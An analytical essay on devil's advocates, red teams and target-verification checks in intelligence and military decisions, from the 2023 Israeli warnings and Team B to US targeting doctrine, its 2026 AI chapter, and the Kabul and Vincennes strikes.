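The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times in the three weeks before Hamas attacked, according to a Channel 12 report summarised in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority was recovering. Most of his colleagues thought Hamas wanted quiet. He made his case in notes on 21 and 26 September, which went to military and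 political decision-makers. He repeated it in a speech at an annual strategic assessment on 26 September, and again the next day in front of the head of military intelligence.

The public knows about these warnings from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, when he already knew what had happened. The dated notes make his account easier to check than most such claims. But by his own account, he had predicted a "confrontation", which could have meant rocket fire. According to The Jerusalem Post, the army's investigators blamed a failure at every level to consider that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion. Someone who believed the September notes might still have prepared for rocket fire instead of an invasion.

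Junior staff had been more specific. In July 2023 a young non-commissioned officer warned her commanders that Hamas intended a massacre in the communities near Gaza, according to Lawfare. IDA, an American research institute, quotes an email from a sergeant known as "V", who wrote shortly before the attack that Hamas's plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied to such warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." The people who had considered the possibility of an invasion were too junior to act on it themselves.

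Israel therefore had both assigned and sincere dissent, and neither changed the outcome. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) attributes the surprise partly to political leaders, whose worldviews and priorities affect whether they challenge, discount or ignore a warning. If this is right, a larger review office would have helped only if leaders had been willing to listen.

The United States considered a similar office after 1973. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to the consensus, and his staff asked senior managers about the idea. Most disliked it. Some argued that the role pushes a person towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows he is playing a part. One wondered what policymakers should do with a dissent that the agencies had no reason to accept. The staff noticed that the managers were most willing to accept the versions least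 likely to have any effect.

In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson suggested, as a compromise, that the agencies normally appoint a devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually significant, clearly controversial or very harmful if wrong. This would have kept objections rare enough to be taken seriously. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the suggestion. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a later director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a "Red Cell", whose memos were meant to provoke thought rather than provide authoritative assessments.

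### Team B and the Soviet threat

In 1976 a presidential advisory board persuaded George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, to let outsiders compete with the agencies' analysts in assessing Soviet forces. There were three contests, on missile accuracy, air defence and Soviet objectives. According to Marchio, the outside teams in the first two worked quietly and constructively with the regular analysts. The outside team on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

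Team B's assessment was flawed despite its members' access to evidence. They had a classified library and could ask for anything else they needed, according to CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). They concluded that the agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet aims, and their report gave prominence to the view that Moscow was seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) rejects the claim that the Soviet build-up left the United States open to such an attack, and adds that even a theoretical ability to carry one out would probably have brought Moscow little political gain.

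Team B's members sometimes treated missing evidence as a bad sign. *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), their report, found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that they might have done so anyway. Almost no finding could count against such a theory, as was also the case with claims about Iraq's aluminium tubes decades later.

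Team B was also partly right. An internal comment, CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge of constant underestimation "far too simplistic" but said Team B's central complaint, that the agencies had put too little effort into understanding how Soviet leaders thought, was "close to the mark". A more sympathetic introduction to extracts from the report, National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), argues that some of the faults Team B identified still distort American assessments.

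The exercise went wrong largely because of its members and its question. Bush and a committee of the advisory board chose the outsiders as political pressure grew against détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. The members were independent of the agencies' assumptions but brought strong ones of their own, so the exercise replaced one possible source of shared error with another. Such errors were also hard to correct because the question concerned Soviet intentions, which can't be measured the way a missile's accuracy can.

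The report soon leaked, and opponents of détente used it to support their case. Richards Heuer, who later designed the method called analysis of competing hypotheses, wrote that the episode reminded him of "predictable failure and entrenched warfare".

### The Syrian reactor in 2007

In April 2007 Israeli officials showed the Americans dozens of photographs of a large building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, that looked very much like the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. A CIA-led task force agreed that it was a reactor, but after Iraq nobody wanted to rely on one group's opinion. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* draws on interviews with the officials involved to describe what they did next.

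They set up two reviews by people who knew nothing about the case. One reviewer was a private-sector analyst with a security clearance, who was assigned to argue that the building was a reactor. He received the photographs but not the location, so that his existing beliefs about Syria couldn't influence him. Within days he identified a North Korean reactor. His answer was probably weaker evidence than it seemed, since he had been told to argue for it.

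The other review was a harder test. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told a group of the agency's weapons analysts to prove that the building was something else. Over a week, they considered a chemical weapons site, a missile facility and a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad, but couldn't explain the photographs of the interior. Their best alternative was a fake reactor, which Assad might have built because he wanted someone to bomb it.

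A failed search for other explanations is good evidence if the searchers are competent and try hard to find one. The team named specific alternatives, so officials could see what it had ruled out and why. But both reviews used the same Israeli photographs, so a clever forgery could have fooled the reviewers in both. American agencies had their own overhead images and had been watching the building since 2005, which reduced this risk.

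Neither review found the plant that Syria would need to extract plutonium from spent fuel, or any work on a warhead. Hayden told Bush that he had high confidence the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme. Hayden (2011) later explained that he had told the president the reactor was part of one, because he could think of no other use for it, but had called his confidence low because the rest of the programme was missing.

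Bush told Olmert that he couldn't justify an attack unless his agencies said that Syria had a weapons programme. It is unclear how much this determined his decision. Zenko writes that Bush worried mainly about the consequences of another pre-emptive attack on a Muslim country. Arms Control Wonk (2011) points out that the participants' memoirs also give conflicting accounts of the debate. Hayden denies that the agencies shaped their finding to discourage a strike.

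Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007 and publicly admitted it in 2018, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. The two governments had seen much the same evidence, but Israel had far more to lose from a Syrian nuclear weapon, and a government in that position can reasonably act on a lower probability. The reviews helped both governments agree on what the building was, but red teams could not tell them how much risk to accept.

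### The bin Laden compound in 2011

In the spring of 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The CIA team leader put the chance at 95%, and most of the others put it at about 80%, according to Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*. The lowest figure was 30% or 40%. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who studied the decision, told WUSF (2014) that this estimate came from a CIA red team whose members were supposed to be sceptical.

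President Barack Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading. According to *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013), he treated the odds as about 50–50. He still approved a raid by US Navy SEALs. In a separate paper on foresight, Friedman and Zeckhauser note that most published accounts agree that he was more pessimistic than his advisers.

His reaction is understandable, but he probably threw information away. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that officials can always reduce a range of probabilities to a single figure. A simple average of 95%, 80% and 40% is about 72%. At 72%, a raid does more good than harm on average even if a mistaken raid does two and a half times as much harm as a correct one does good. At 50%, it does so only if the harm of a mistake is smaller than the benefit of success. Anyone who thought the harm would be twice the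 benefit should therefore have approved the raid at 72% and rejected it at 50%.

A simple average isn't quite right either, because one of the figures came from a red team told to be sceptical. Such a team will tend to give a low number whether or not bin Laden is there, so its number is weak evidence and its reasons are more useful. If the team had found another plausible resident who would explain the walls and the secrecy, the other analysts should have lowered their estimates. They should hardly have changed them if it had only pointed out that the evidence was circumstantial, since they knew that already.

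Bin Laden was in the compound, but one outcome doesn't show that an estimate of 40% was foolish. The choice of action also mattered, because a raiding team can check who is in the house.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer designed this technique to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation that conflicts with the fewest items, even if more evidence appears to support another.

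Here is an invented example about the building that might be a weapons store:

| Evidence | Weapons store | Bakery | Smugglers' warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks in the yard at night | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A caller mentions "stock" | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Crates inside | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No guards at the gate | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Smoke from the chimney before dawn | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts |
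| **Conflicts** | **2** | **0** | **1** |

An analyst who started with the idea of a weapons store could find three pieces of evidence for it and stop looking. The table shows that those three pieces fit a bakery equally well, so only the missing guards and the smoke help distinguish between the explanations.

The method has a serious gap, though, because its table has no place for how likely each explanation was before the evidence came in. Without the last two pieces of evidence, all three explanations would tie at zero. But if the town has 50 bakeries for every weapons store, and the evidence is equally likely from both, the building is 50 times as likely to be a bakery. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) points out that the technique departs from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, when some explanations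 are much more likely than others at the start.

The table can also hide a shared error, for example if the missing guards and the smoke both come from one photograph of the wrong building. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, warn that going through the evidence item by item discourages analysts from noticing such connections. Deception is also a problem, because a weapons store hidden behind a working bakery would fit the evidence in every row, and the analyst can't use the table to judge how likely that trick is.

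The technique appears in American and British training handbooks, but researchers have tested it only a few times. The 2019 study randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without it on a problem with a known correct probability. The trained analysts didn't follow all of its steps. They were also less likely than the others to use information about how common each possibility was, the weakness one would expect from the table. The evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias was mixed.

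An earlier paper, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), measured accuracy in the same experiment. The analysts who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained group. Because the two papers share one set of analysts, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Mandel and colleagues did reduce the average error, by 61%, when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts.

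The 2024 paper tested the layout of the table. The standard layout didn't reduce confirmation bias, but swapping the rows and columns did. In a second study, most of the intelligence analysts showed no such bias. If that holds more widely, the technique may address a problem that many analysts don't have. The table could still be useful as a record, since a supervisor can use it to ask why the analysts left out a possibility such as a bakery.

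### When dissent becomes a ritual

Many critics think assigned dissent is just for show. They argue that everyone knows the devil's advocate doesn't mean it, so people listen politely, feel they have considered the alternatives and carry on with more confidence than before. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested part of this claim.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people also preferred a low award. A third person either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted all the arguments, and the dissenter's were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts. *Devil's advocate versus authentic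 dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate mainly led them to think of more support for their original view.

In the 2001 study, Nemeth and her colleagues counted and rated the solutions that participants came up with. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the position he was arguing, some knew that he disagreed with it, and others weren't told. A sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate, even the one who believed the argument he had been assigned to make. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth attributes this partly to the difficulty of really arguing with someone who is pretending.

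Other evidence is more favorable to the role. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) examined when groups of three would keep backing a losing choice as they repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. Groups did this less when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. Assigning the role may therefore help people voice an existing disagreement, even if it can't easily create one.

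The participants in these experiments were dividing money or judging a compensation case, not deciding whether to bomb a reactor. A CIA weapons analyst with a week and a full file can find facts that nobody else has noticed, and those facts are just as useful if the analyst doesn't believe the position they were assigned to argue. The experiments held the arguments constant, so they could not measure this benefit. The distinction between finding new facts and arguing sincerely may also matter for language models assigned as critics.

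The reactor case fits this more hopeful view. Hayden's analysts had a narrow question and a director waiting for the answer, and they had to produce an alternative that others could examine. Israel's review office in 2023 had none of these advantages. It was warning about an enemy's intentions, and its readers were used to its dissent.

Still, these successes are limited evidence for red teams, because neither shows an assigned dissenter stopping an action that would otherwise have happened. In 2007 the red team supported what officials already believed. This reassured them, but it would have reassured them just as much if the photographs had misled everyone. In 2011 the red team disagreed, and the president went ahead. Dissenters may have stopped other actions in secret, but cancelled raids rarely make the news, so the public record can't show how often this happens.

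After the failure of October 2023, Israeli military intelligence began a major reform. Its officials now say they want a change of mindset, including a willingness to listen to junior soldiers who challenge the prevailing view, according to Israel National News' *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence*. The same reform aims to shorten the time between identifying a target and firing at it, which would leave less time for anyone to object.

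## Checking a target before a planned strike

Several of the people who handle a planned target can stop the strike, while devil's advocates and red teams can only persuade. A board can reject the target, a commander can take it off the list, and a crew can call off the attack. Planned strikes also allow more time for checking than other strikes, so human checks are most likely to work here.

The main public guide to the American process is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018). Newer editions came out in September 2024 and April 2026, but neither is public, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. The table shows how binding each step was in the 2018 edition.

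| Step | Mandatory in 2018? |
|---|---|
| Target development | Yes, until there is enough intelligence to meet operational and legal requirements |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | No, the commander decides whether to ask for it |
| Validation | Yes, by a board or a similar body |
| No-strike check | Yes, because places on the list are protected and are not targets |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Yes, for each type of weapon that planners might use |
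| Legal advice | Partly: a lawyer must be available, and commanders should consult one |
| Command approval | Yes, though the commander can delegate it |
| Recheck before the attack | Partly: crews must identify the target, but how much more they check depends on the case |

### Building the case for a target

Analysts usually begin with a whole enemy system, such as air defence or the fuel industry, and work out which parts matter most and which are easiest to damage. For a fuel depot, they would ask how much fuel the enemy holds in reserve, how soon the loss would affect the fighting and how long repairs would take. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes further questions in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on target development, *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), such as how the enemy is likely to react. The answers help a commander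 avoid wasting bombs, but the questions all assume that the site has been correctly identified as a fuel depot.

What a building is used for can be harder to determine than what it looks like. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes a target's physical features, which sensors can detect, from its function. The Air Force warns that people usually can't observe function directly and may have to speculate about it. A satellite picture can show thick walls and a loading bay, but an analyst has to infer whether the building holds weapons or flour.

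Analysts put much of their work into annotated images, which go into the target's electronic folder. Under the 2016 instruction, the heading of each image should show the date of the latest intelligence, the date of the picture, and codes for the analyst who made it and a second analyst who checked it. This second review is one of the few required steps that directly checks the facts. It should catch a wrong label or an outline around the wrong building, but it is less likely to catch an error in the source, because the second analyst may have only the same picture and reports.

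Certified analysts also measure, in three dimensions, the exact point where a precision weapon should hit. This can create false confidence because the measurement only gives the location of the building in the picture. A bomb can hit that point perfectly even if analysts chose the wrong building.

Old information is another source of error. If suitable material on a building already exists, analysts must reuse it unless it is inaccurately placed or too old for the regional command's standards. Each command decides how often to recheck its material, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend every five years. If, for example, 2% of the buildings on file changed use each year, checking every five years would leave about 5% of records wrong at any given time, because the average record would be two and a half years old. Checking every year would leave about 1% wrong. In a list of 1,000 targets,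 that would mean about 10 errors instead of 50.

Someone who notices an error in target material may not be able to fix it, because only the organisation that created the material can change or delete it. This protects the records from careless editing, but a correction then depends on a request reaching the right office in time. The Joint Chiefs treat such failures as serious. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) points out that they used bold type to warn that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions".

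### Why vetting is optional

In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the command check whether a target is what the folder describes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend it for targets that the commander thinks analysts may have misidentified, or that may have both military and civilian uses. The agencies only advise the commander, who keeps the authority to strike regardless of their advice. They do not share responsibility for the risk.

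Vetting is optional because the agencies are short of staff. If they had to vet every target, they would have less time for the riskiest ones. This is a good argument if commanders can tell which targets are risky.

Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 50 errors. The agencies have time either to vet 200 targets thoroughly and find 80% of the errors among them, or to look briefly at all 1,000 and find 30%. The brief look finds 15 errors. Thorough vetting finds 24 if commanders choose 200 targets that include 30 of the errors. If they choose no better than chance, the 200 targets include about 10 errors, and vetting finds about 8.

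Commanders who choose which targets to vet are likely to miss the errors that nobody suspects. A bridge that carries both tanks and school buses obviously has two uses, so a commander may well send it for vetting. A building that has been on file as a barracks for years doesn't look doubtful, even if the soldiers have left and a clinic has moved in. The agencies could vet a small random sample of the targets that commanders don't send for vetting. They would catch only a few errors, but they would learn roughly how many the commanders were missing.

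An agency's reply may also reflect concerns other than whether the facts are right. The National Security Agency's replies, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "vetting votes", can include a statement of what intelligence the United States would gain or lose from a strike. For example, the agency might oppose bombing a telephone exchange because it is listening to the calls. That objection is legitimate, but because replies can rest on such concerns, a commander should ask what the agency checked before treating its agreement as confirmation.

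The shortage gets worse as lists grow. If software helps staff propose 5,000 targets instead of 1,000, and the agencies still have time to vet only 200, the share they vet falls from 20% to 4%.

### Validation and the no-strike list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff write in their 2018 doctrine that candidate targets go through validation "once vetted", although they make vetting optional in the paragraph before. A member of the validation board who read only about validation could reasonably assume that the intelligence agencies had already checked every target.

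Validated targets go onto one of two lists, depending on whether restrictions apply to them. For example, a commander might restrict attacks on mobile-phone towers that American forces also use. Commanders can remove targets later, but the Joint Chiefs warn that removing even one can make a whole list ineffective. This can be true, since an enemy that loses three of its four fuel depots may manage with the fourth. But the warning also makes it harder to remove a doubtful target, because anyone who questions it may seem to be putting the whole plan at risk.

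Staff update the no-strike list continuously. A listed building can still become a lawful target if the enemy uses it for military purposes. A building's absence from the list is even less conclusive, because the building may be unprotected or staff may just not have added it.

The two kinds of list may also share their errors. In 2018, the target lists, the no-strike list and the text in target folders all came from one national database, which copied its contents between hundreds of sites. This kept users up to date but could spread a mistake everywhere. If the database still describes a clinic as a barracks, the folder will too, and the no-strike list will help only if someone has entered the clinic separately. Otherwise, a reviewer who compares the folder with the list is comparing two products of the same faulty record. RUSI's account of the Minab school strike attributes it to faulty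 historical data, which suggests that this danger is real.

NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope software could compare targets with public websites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Even a mediocre public map could be a useful check, because its errors should be largely unrelated to those in the military database. But it can also be wrong or out of date, and it won't show whether soldiers are using a school.

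### Civilian harm, legal advice and approval

Trained and certified staff normally estimate the harm to civilians. A specialised office of the Department of Energy produces population density tables to help them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow anyone to decide on a strike based only on a casualty figure or a mechanical calculation.

Commands are supposed to send the strikes they expect to be most harmful to the secretary of defense or the president for review, but a factual mistake early in the process can lower the estimate of civilian deaths and prevent that review. Suppose a command refers any strike that it expects to kill more than 20 civilians. If the target file describes a shelter holding 60 people as an empty warehouse, the estimate could be close to zero, and nobody would refer the strike.

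Under the rule on legal advice, the commander's lawyer or a representative must be immediately available, but commanders only "should" consult one. The Joint Chiefs recommend involving lawyers early, which gives the lawyers a better chance to ask about the evidence before other people have worked on the target for weeks.

Before deciding to strike a target, the joint force commander should consider the intelligence agencies' concerns. The agencies should have a chance to raise those concerns again, especially if the decision comes long after validation. This is a sensible guard against outdated information. But if nobody asked the agencies to vet the target, they may have no concerns to raise again.

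The commander's target list often contains more targets than the available forces can attack, so planners draw a line under the ones they expect to reach. It would make sense to concentrate further checks on the facts about targets above the line, but the line is only an estimate, and forces may also attack targets below it.

### Looking again before the attack

A planned target can change between approval and attack. Before the strike, staff should consider whether it still serves the commander's objectives and whether its location is accurate. Crews must also identify it, for example by sight or from its electronic signals. For planned targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe these steps as simply confirming earlier decisions, though the steps can lead to a change or cancellation.

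A crew can confirm that a building is the one in the target folder much more easily than it can confirm what the building is used for. Visible markings sometimes help, since hospitals may display a red cross or red crescent and cultural sites a blue and white shield, but ordinary homes have no such markings.

The duty to cancel an attack on an unlawful target applies only after someone has noticed the problem, and it doesn't specify how thoroughly anyone must check. The Joint Chiefs also require precautions to avoid excessive civilian casualties, and tell planners they "should" make sure they are attacking military objectives. Requiring the same amount of checking for every strike would make little sense, because the value of another check depends on the target.

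Suppose a target is 95% likely to be genuine, and that a correct strike is worth 1 and a mistaken one −9. An immediate strike is then worth (0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 9), or 0.50, on average. Now suppose that another day of surveillance would expose 80% of mistaken targets but also wrongly rule out 5% of genuine ones. Forces would then hit a genuine target about 90% of the time and a mistaken one 1% of the time, which is worth about 0.81 on average. Waiting is better unless the chance of losing the target in the meantime is more than about 38%.

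Forces can usually spend an extra day watching a building because it can't move, whereas a missile launcher on a truck may be gone within the hour. Delay can still matter for some buildings, since the enemy can empty a weapons store or use the weapons in it. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that demand for intelligence collection has generally exceeded supply, so an extra day watching one building may leave another unwatched.

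Warnings can protect civilians even when every check has failed. If a clinic is wrongly listed in the database as a barracks, a warning could still give its patients time to leave. American forces must give a warning before bombarding a place where civilians are present, unless they need surprise.

### How allied procedures compare

American allies use some of the same categories. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2009) replaced the terms "planned" and "immediate" targeting with "deliberate" and "dynamic" to match allied doctrine.

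A larger difference with NATO concerns who can be targeted. In its reservations to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the United States objected to wording that allowed targeting against a range of actors and not only adversaries. American forces conduct joint targeting only against an adversary named in an approved plan or order, so staff cannot select targets before that approval. This limits whom the United States may attack, but staff still have to find out whether a particular building belongs to that adversary.

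Allies may also contribute intelligence on targets the United States plans to strike, under agreements with the regional command. They can add new information if they have their own sources and do not rely only on the American target folder.

### The unreleased 2026 doctrine

The edition approved in April 2026 is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, so Bloomberg's quotations are the main public evidence of what it says about AI. NDTV reports that a new chapter on the future of targeting envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current systems a human initiates them. The edition also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

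Bloomberg's reporters interpret this as opening the way for AI to make critical wartime decisions, and call it the most explicit sign so far that the Pentagon is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. The quotations support the first claim better than the second. The doctrine's writers clearly expect more autonomy, but nothing in the quoted text removes a step from the current process. They wrote "may", and "initiates actions" could mean pointing a drone's camera at a building or firing at it.

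A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This claim is about current practice, so it doesn't contradict a chapter about the future. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions "significant" and said the main updates were the AI chapter and a greater focus on reducing civilian harm.

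Some of the caution in the new edition predates recent AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 2018 that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications", though Bloomberg's reporters describe an appendix to the new edition as adding that warning. In an example from the 2018 appendix, software could pass weather data straight to planners who didn't understand its weaknesses or know whether a specialist had reviewed it, and they might then choose targets using expired information.

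In other quoted warnings, the doctrine says that the armed forces must avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and that using AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines". According to Bloomberg, the doctrine does not provide them.

The new doctrine also gives AI a role in verification, where it may compare data from several platforms to corroborate what they have collected. This would be valuable if the platforms provided different evidence about the building's use. But if the software matched three new pictures to the same old database entry, it might count three confirmations when it had confirmed only the building's location.

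The quotations do not show whether vetting is still optional. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the Air Force reissued its own targeting doctrine on 1 May with updates from JP 3-60, including 50 revised definitions, and added requirements on reducing and responding to civilian harm. Some rules from 2018 may therefore no longer apply.

### Software that only recommends

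In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would introduce AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described a network of AI agents that would get information to commanders faster while keeping human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that their design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion, and campaigners want a stronger guarantee of meaningful human control.

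The directive probably does not reach software that only recommends a target. Lawmakers on the House Armed Services Committee are worried about AI that generates target lists or operational plans. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, their version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said this would be a "big change", which suggests that the directive does not already cover planning software.

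That evidence is only indirect, and the boundary between a weapon and a planning aid is unclear. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for updating the definitions. Suppose a program ranks targets and sends the top one to a drone, which attacks when an operator presses a button. Reviewers could treat the drone as the weapon and the program as a planning aid, or treat both as one weapon system.

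Even if the directive doesn't apply, a target that software recommends should still go through the ordinary process. But the people in that process judge individual targets. Someone also has to test the software by measuring how often its recommendations are wrong and in what conditions, which a board can't learn from a single target folder.

Requiring a human to make the final decision does not solve this problem, because software that only recommends targets meets that requirement even if the person who approves them can't tell which recommendations are wrong. The Pentagon uses tools from the AI company Anthropic on classified networks, but the two fell out over such limits. Anthropic wanted humans to make the final decision to use force, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons".

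A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Extending the policy to all planning software would overwhelm reviewers, because military planners use software for many routine tasks, such as scheduling flights. Reviewers would need a rule for deciding which programs influence the choice of targets enough to justify a review.

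## Checks made in minutes

When a target is moving or an attack seems to be under way, only a few quick checks remain from the planned-strike process. A review board can't meet while a missile is flying towards a ship, but the crew must still positively identify what it is about to shoot at. It may be able to compare one sensor with another, or ask another unit what it sees. A more senior officer may also be listening and can order the crew to hold fire.

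A call to someone else helps only if that person knows something the caller doesn't. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American helicopter commander read the wrong grid coordinate from his navigation system, according to GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress. His mistake made two vehicles appear to be where ground forces had reported an enemy sighting. The ground commander relied on the same wrong position when he authorised the attack, and the vehicles were American.

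An order to hold fire can also fail, because crews have a right to defend themselves. DVIDS's *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*, a US military news report, describes how two F-16 pilots flying home over Afghanistan in 2002 mistook flashes below for ground fire. Airborne controllers told one pilot to stand by and then to "hold fire", but he declared self-defence and dropped a 500-pound bomb on a Canadian position. Crews could hardly survive without this right, but it makes hold orders least effective when crews are frightened, which is when they need them most.

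### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, near the end of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, three men and seven children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, investigated. His report is classified, but the U.S. Department of Defense summarised it in a fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). He interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 directly involved in the strike. They had believed they were stopping an imminent attack on Kabul airport, where a bombing three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans.

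The strike began with a tip that someone in a Toyota Corolla would carry out an attack, CBS News reports. The strike cell followed a white Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, for eight hours. He stopped at a place that analysts linked to the Islamic State, and they saw someone hand over a computer bag. The airport bomber had also used a computer bag, and Said told reporters the similarity "wasn't lost on people", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The cell had no intelligence from the ground and was tracking several vehicles at once. Said thought the likely failure was "not the intelligence, but the correlation", so the tip may have been sound and the analysts may have attached it to the wrong car.

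Stopping at a building and carrying a bag are weak evidence, because innocent people do both all the time. Suppose analysts start with a 5% belief that they have the right Corolla, then see three things, each twice as likely from an attacker as from an innocent driver. If the observations are independent, the probability should rise to about 30%. If the analysts overrate each one, treating it as five times as likely from an attacker, they will reach 87% without inventing any evidence.

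Watching for eight hours could also have made a mistake more likely. An ordinary driver with a 10% chance of doing something that looks suspicious in any given hour has a 57% chance of doing so at least once in eight hours. To use the time well, the analysts would have had to count the uneventful hours as evidence of his innocence.

CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* recounts that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed in real time. Said's team found the child in the same footage. In Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, he says he had "the luxury of time" to study over weeks what the strike team had to judge in hours. His team also knew that children had died there, which makes a small figure on a screen much easier to find. Still, two minutes is long enough to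 call off a launch if one person's only job is to look for civilians.

Said recommended something similar. Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* describes a red team that would sit with the strike cell during fast self-defence strikes and question its conclusions. The red team would see the same video as everyone else, so it couldn't correct flaws in the footage, but it could ask how many other white Corollas were on the road that day, or how an aid worker's errands would look from above. The Pentagon's fact sheet recommends procedures against confirmation bias and a review of how strike teams check for civilians. It mentions no new power to stop a strike, so this red team, too, could only try to persuade the strike cell.

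Said found no violation of law and no criminal negligence. He called the strike an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He also warned against drawing wider conclusions from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme. The threat and the deadline were unusual, but analysts watching strangers from the air have to interpret ordinary behaviour in any strike. Even after the strike, officials rushed the first reviews and got the facts wrong.

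### Two cruisers that fired on friendly or civilian aircraft

The analysts in Kabul were interpreting ambiguous behaviour, but a crew can also hold to its expectations when the data plainly contradict them. U.S. Naval Institute (1989) describes an early case from the 1943 invasion of Sicily. Allied gunners mistook low-flying transport planes for raiders and opened fire, suspecting that the American paratroopers dropping from them were parachuted mines. The gunners destroyed 23 of the 144 planes.

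Better equipment didn't remove the problem. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and fighters. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the crew's memories with the ship's recorded data. Several remembered the aircraft descending towards them, but the recordings showed it climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. An operator had earlier reported a military code, which probably came from a different aircraft at the airport. After someone identified the aircraft as an F-14, the crew interpreted later information to fit that identification. The investigators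 called this "scenario fulfillment".

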